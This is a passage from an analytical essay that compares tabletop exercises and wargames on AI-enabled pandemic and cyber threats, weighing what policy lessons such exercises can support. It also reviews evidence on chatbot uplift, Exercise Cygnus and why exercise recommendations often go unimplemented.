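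The Munich group preferred managed access and RAND's participants preferred surveillance, but they were answering different questions. NTI asked the Munich group how to stop people from misusing design tools, and surveillance was not among its six options, although participants praised it in discussion. RAND asked its participants what the American government should do once a virus was spreading. At that point, checks on the users of AI tools are too late to stop that virus, though they might still slow groups trying to copy it.

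Managed access is meant to keep out people with bad intentions, like the extremists in NTI's scenario, but a legitimate laboratory that passes every check can still have an accident. Early warning helps whether a virus comes from an attack, an accident or nature, which is one reason it has such broad support. After its 2024 simulation, FP Analytics listed disease detection and surveillance among the uses of AI to encourage, and NTI recommends the same. Surveillance doesn't restrict anyone's research, so participants had little reason to object to it apart from the cost.

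A third set of exercises, on cyber misuse, helps show which results depend on biology. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that RAND Europe ran with policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, and the government lost the influence it had through FlowGPT's developer. Managed access to biological tools would face the same problem if a comparable tool were free to download elsewhere.

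The European officials wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because they had spent much of the exercise arguing about what they were facing. Participants in the other exercises also discussed thresholds, but for different purposes. Munich participants wanted an international forum to discuss what level of AI capability should trigger intervention, and RAND's American players were concerned with escalation between states. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. So there is broad agreement that governments should set thresholds early, but they would need at least three kinds, and agreeing on one would not settle the others.

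The results differ more seriously on how far governments should rely on developers. Munich participants thought developers should take the lead because they understand their models much better than regulators do. In the European exercises, officials could not tell how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on the developer's assessment, which might have been biased. They wanted independent technical staff who could test the model. Panjabi, too, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

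The difference in settings explains part of this. Many biological design tools come from university laboratories, whereas FlowGPT's developer was a national champion with a commercial interest in playing down the risk. The participants also differed. The Munich group had very few serving officials and included two people from a company with experience of voluntary screening. NTI's authors came closer to the Europeans' view than their own participants did. They want government institutes to test the safeguards that industry designs and proposes, so that developers are not the only ones judging whether the safeguards work.

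## How much can such an exercise tell us?

Organisers use tabletop exercises to collect expert judgments, find gaps in plans, build relationships and persuade leaders that a problem matters. The evidence is better for some of these uses than for others, and none of it is strong. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, screened 439 papers and found 15 with usable lessons on running exercises well. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Ten described a single exercise, and most relied on participants' feedback and designers' reflections. Chambers and colleagues add that there are few studies of whether exercises improve performance in real emergencies, and that these mostly concern healthcare settings and first responders.

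### Finding gaps and building relationships

Exercises can reveal gaps in a plan when the participants are responsible for it. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* describes 31 exercises that RAND researchers ran with health departments in 13 American states between 2003 and 2006. Nearly all the departments struggled with the same things. Staff were often unsure who should take laboratory samples from patients and who should transport them, and in a few places the police were surprised to learn that transport was their job. Plans for extra hospital capacity proved inadequate under modest questioning. One participant said the department had pop-up tents but nobody to staff them.

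These discoveries are useful because they are specific and someone in the room could fix them. But departments often named gaps they already knew about from earlier exercises or real outbreaks and had not fixed because they lacked time or did not know how. RAND therefore began ending its exercises by having each department draft a plan for up to three problems. Departments tested in later years seemed to do better, but RAND never tested the same one twice, so it could not show that any department had improved.

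Participants are less sure that exercises find gaps. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) describes 12 influenza exercises with 558 participants in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Where the question was asked, between 50 and 77 percent of participants agreed that the exercise had identified important gaps, while at least 82 percent planned to use what they had learned. One possible reason is that a discussion cannot test whether equipment and procedures work. Some officials may also have been uncomfortable pointing out their own government's weaknesses.

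The same participants praised the exercises for building relationships across ministries and borders. Countries that had held exercises together later reported that this helped them respond to the 2009 influenza pandemic. That is rare evidence from a real emergency, but it is self-reported. The countries also belonged to regional disease surveillance networks, so their officials might have worked well together without the exercises.

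Neither use fits the Munich exercise closely. The participants had no plan to test, and the main gap they identified was that existing security arrangements cannot handle AI-enabled threats, which is too general a problem for any one of them to fix. Some participants now work with NTI on AI and biology, which may be a benefit of the exercise, though people in such a small field tend to know each other already.

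### What one discussion can show about expert judgment

The Munich exercise is mostly useful as a record of what 14 well-informed people thought. NTI followed one of RAND's main lessons, that an exercise should force participants to make specific decisions. Asking participants whether to adopt, reject or further explore each of six measures produces clearer answers than asking what governments should do about AI.

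RAND also learned to give each exercise one main objective, because the objective determines whether the facilitator should step in when participants go wrong. Stepping in helps to teach them, but it distorts the result if the aim is to record their judgment. NTI wanted both to raise awareness and to gather recommendations. It briefed participants on the lack of safeguards before asking what to do about it, so their answers partly reflect what NTI chose to tell them.

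NTI ran the exercise once, and the participants heard each other speak. If a respected participant praised managed access early on, others may have followed, so the result is closer to one observation than to 14 independent ones. NTI also had no comparison group. Similar people given the six options without the fictional pandemic might have put managed access first too, so nobody can tell whether the scenario changed anyone's mind.

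The scenario also assumes that the attack succeeds. Severance and colleagues report that participants thought the exercise "demonstrated" that AI tools offer technically feasible ways to engineer pandemic pathogens. The exercise could not have demonstrated this, because the organisers wrote the scenario so that the tools worked. The participants' view may still be right, but it rests on what they knew beforehand. The successful attack may also have affected their recommendations. If a DNA supplier had spotted the group's order and called the police, the discussion might have focused more on DNA screening.

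NTI chose the participants, wrote the findings and had already proposed managed access. The finding in favour of managed access would be more convincing if someone without a stake in the measure had recorded the discussion, or if NTI had published the individual ratings. The participants' doubts about built-in screening deserve extra weight, because NTI had also proposed that measure and had no obvious reason to exaggerate doubts about it.

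Severance and colleagues call the scenario representative of a much broader array of AI-enabled threats and say this makes its lessons relevant to a wider range of risks. A single scenario cannot support that claim. Managed access, for example, suits a scenario in which outsiders misuse a tool, but it would do less against a government that builds its own.

### Wargames as a research method

Some political scientists think games can produce real evidence. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue that games let researchers study rare events and decisions that are hard to observe. There has been no AI-engineered pandemic from which to study how governments respond, so the argument applies well to this subject.

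The case for these exercises rests on ecological validity, or how closely people's behaviour in a test matches their behaviour in the real world. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, summarises four reasons why wargames might have greater ecological validity than surveys. Wargames are more immersive, and their players more closely resemble actual decision-makers, interact with each other, and face the consequences of their own choices.

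The Munich exercise had experienced participants, a live discussion and mock news videos to draw people in. But it lacked consequences, because nothing the participants said could change the story. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues count consequences among the defining features of a wargame, so the exercise was not a wargame by their definition. Their arguments apply better to role-playing games with feedback.

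Tecott, who teaches at the US Naval War College, likes the method but doubts that realism alone is enough. She argues that when the imagined stakes are millions of deaths, it is a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would under such stress. She also warns that the people who decide the results of players' moves sometimes push a game in the direction they want. A designer who wants players to leave more worried about a danger may also build a different game from one who wants to measure how they respond to it.

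The AI strategy game Intelligence Rising shows both the value and the limits of repeating an exercise. Teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Each turn, they choose policies and research investments without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator determines the results, sometimes by rolling a die. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common moves. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, though this did not guarantee a good ending. Games often went better when states cooperated.

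Some of their other results came from the game's rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and in most games companies did outpace governments. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, because they wanted players to consider that possibility. Repeating the game 43 times doesn't test these assumptions. The thefts are better evidence because players chose to commit them, although the game gave teams "cyber power" to use.

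Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the three facilitators whose impressions they report helped design the game and write the article. The facilitators filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and many of the players came from groups already interested in AI risk.

### What better exercises would add

Simple arithmetic shows the value of repeated runs. If each new group of participants has the same chance, *p*, of preferring managed access, and the groups do not influence each other, the chance that all *n* groups prefer it is *pⁿ*. A common lower limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent.

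| Runs, all with the same result | Lowest plausible value of *p* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 43 | 93% |

If one group reaches a conclusion, it's still possible that only one in 20 similar groups would agree. If ten groups all reached it, that would rule out a share below about three in four. RAND's ten sessions of Viral Uplift can therefore show more reliably than the Munich exercise which conclusions come up regularly. Girven says each run in RAND's series adds data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. But the calculation applies only to similar groups using the same scenario, and they could all be wrong for the same reason.

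Tecott suggests running "treatment" and "control" games that differ in one respect. NTI could give one group the Munich scenario and another a version in which the attackers cause the same pandemic without AI. If both groups asked for the same safeguards, the AI in the story would not be driving the recommendations. A version in which the attack fails would show how much the 60 million deaths affect the recommendations.

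Surveying participants before and after an exercise would show whether anyone changed their mind. Chambers and colleagues recommend such surveys for exercises meant to teach, and one of the studies they reviewed followed up with participants after one and six months. In Munich, each participant could have rated the six measures privately on arrival and again at the end, at almost no cost. With only 14 people, the ratings would be weak evidence, but they would separate the opinions participants brought with them from those they formed during the exercise.

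### Is the scenario plausible?

The Munich participants called the scenario realistic, given current AI tools and those they expected soon. They compared the fictional group with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, and with al Qaeda's weapons programme. Both groups' efforts failed, mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or the authorities caught them first. Several participants also described the scenario as the kind of event that security professionals find realistic despite its assumed low probability.

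Arnold and Mauroni (August 2026) object to this way of thinking in *Possible Is Not Plausible*. They argue that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses a chemical weapon in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. They say speculative scenarios, often from people in other fields, similarly drowned out specialists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They want policymakers to rely more on data about current trends.

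Part of this criticism does not apply to the Munich exercise, where the participants included the head of a military microbiology institute. Arnold and Mauroni also do not show that AI scenarios caused the loss of expertise they describe; they argue instead that speculation spread as expertise shrank. Congress ended an annual report on countering such weapons in 2013, and the Defense Department closed an advisory committee in 2019, well before AI-enabled pathogens became a prominent worry. The objection is still serious because senior officials have limited time, and a vivid story can take up more of it than the risk deserves.

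The best reply is that data on current trends cannot reveal a new kind of attack until someone attempts it, and safeguards take years to build. A small chance of an enormous disaster can also justify a lot of spending, but judging whether it does requires a probability, which the exercise does not provide. If the scenario's pandemic had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its 60 million deaths would average 6,000 a year. At one in ten million, the average would be six. The reply is stronger for measures that are useful anyway, such as outbreak detection, than for managed access, whose value depends more on how much AI helps attackers.

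Outside evidence on that is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) report a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The models date from a few months after the Munich exercise, so the trial is a fair test of how much chatbots could help beginners at about that time.

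The trial does not refute the scenario, because the scenario involved trained virologists using specialised design tools. The participants broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated attackers could do this at the time. The trial counts more against their expectation that less skilled people could soon do it too, though a non-significant result does not rule out a modest effect, and newer models are more capable.

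In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed its first documented cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to NTI, the company judged users' intentions from technical signs, such as the type of pathogen, and from context, such as whether they hid their identity. Its safeguards did not stop everything, and in one case the model answered because the research could have had a legitimate purpose. These cases show that the risk is no longer purely hypothetical and that checking users is hard. They do not show that anyone came close to a weapon, or that AI gave these users something they could not have found elsewhere.

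The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the Munich finding may suggest. Some people may well be seeking this kind of help from AI, and skilled people probably gain more from it than beginners. The full scenario also requires a capable group to want a pandemic, avoid detection, make the virus and release it successfully. If each step had a 50% chance of happening given the previous ones, the chance of all four would be one in 16. A well-made video makes this easy to forget because it shows every step succeeding.

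### When people mistake a scenario for a prediction

After the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, some people falsely claimed that NTI's 2021 exercise had predicted it, or even that someone had planned the outbreak. The scenario and the real outbreak had little in common beyond the virus's name and the approximate date, and the real death toll was a tiny fraction of the fictional one. Organisers who regularly write scenarios about known threats will sometimes choose one that soon appears in the news.

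The Munich scenario opens on 15 July 2026, when the fictional virus has already reached 13 countries. No such outbreak had occurred by that date, but this is not evidence that the scenario was implausible, since NTI presumably chose the date to make the story feel close.

### Do exercises change policy?

An article in War on the Rocks argues that a wargame has value only if it leaves its players or sponsors better able to do what they need to do. By that standard, persuading people is a legitimate purpose, but there is little good evidence that exercises achieve it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that players greatly changed their beliefs about AI, but they describe this as an impression and are running separate surveys. Players who do change their minds may still not change policy.

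In the British government's Exercise Cygnus, officials responded to a fictional influenza pandemic from 18 to 20 October 2016. This was a command post exercise, which is more elaborate than a tabletop exercise because officials practise using their real crisis structures. More than 950 people took part, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). Many worked for the bodies that would have to respond to a real pandemic, so Cygnus had a much better chance of changing policy than the Munich exercise.

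The official report on Exercise Cygnus concluded that Britain's command structures were sound but its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient (released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). The government accepted all 22 of the report's recommendations. Some had visible results, including a draft influenza bill that officials could quickly adapt when COVID-19 arrived. In September 2018 the health service also ran a follow-up, Exercise Pica, because Cygnus had left out family doctors and other primary care (separate document, UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

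Much of the rest went unfinished. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the 22 recommendations were incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 struck, including work on fitting protective equipment and expanding social care. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that the British programme was already two years behind schedule by 2019 and that preparations for a no-deal Brexit delayed it further. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that the government took forward actions on all 22 recommendations, which can be true even if some of those actions were not finished.

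Secrecy made matters worse. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that central government had withheld the lessons from local government. The health department had not meant to publish the report, but released a redacted version in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) includes a section headed "A lack of action" in its chapter on learning from experience.

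Carrying out every recommendation from Cygnus would still have left a large gap. The government says the exercise was not meant to consider other kinds of pandemic or how to prevent widespread transmission. A summary of the Inquiry's findings by NHS Providers (2024) lists too little attention to systems for testing, tracing and isolating people among the failures in British planning. Cygnus could hardly have exposed that gap, because its designers had left the question out. NTI's exercise similarly started after the virus had begun spreading, which gave participants little reason to examine how someone might have stopped the attack earlier.

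The Inquiry recommends a pandemic exercise across the United Kingdom at least every three years. It also wants governments to publish their findings within three months, followed by an action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. NTI publishes its reports, although the Munich one took ten months. But NTI addresses its recommendations to "national governments" and "international partners" in general, and none of them has to accept the advice or explain a delay. Most of the follow-up so far has come from NTI itself, which was already working on these safeguards, so it is hard to credit the exercise with much of it.
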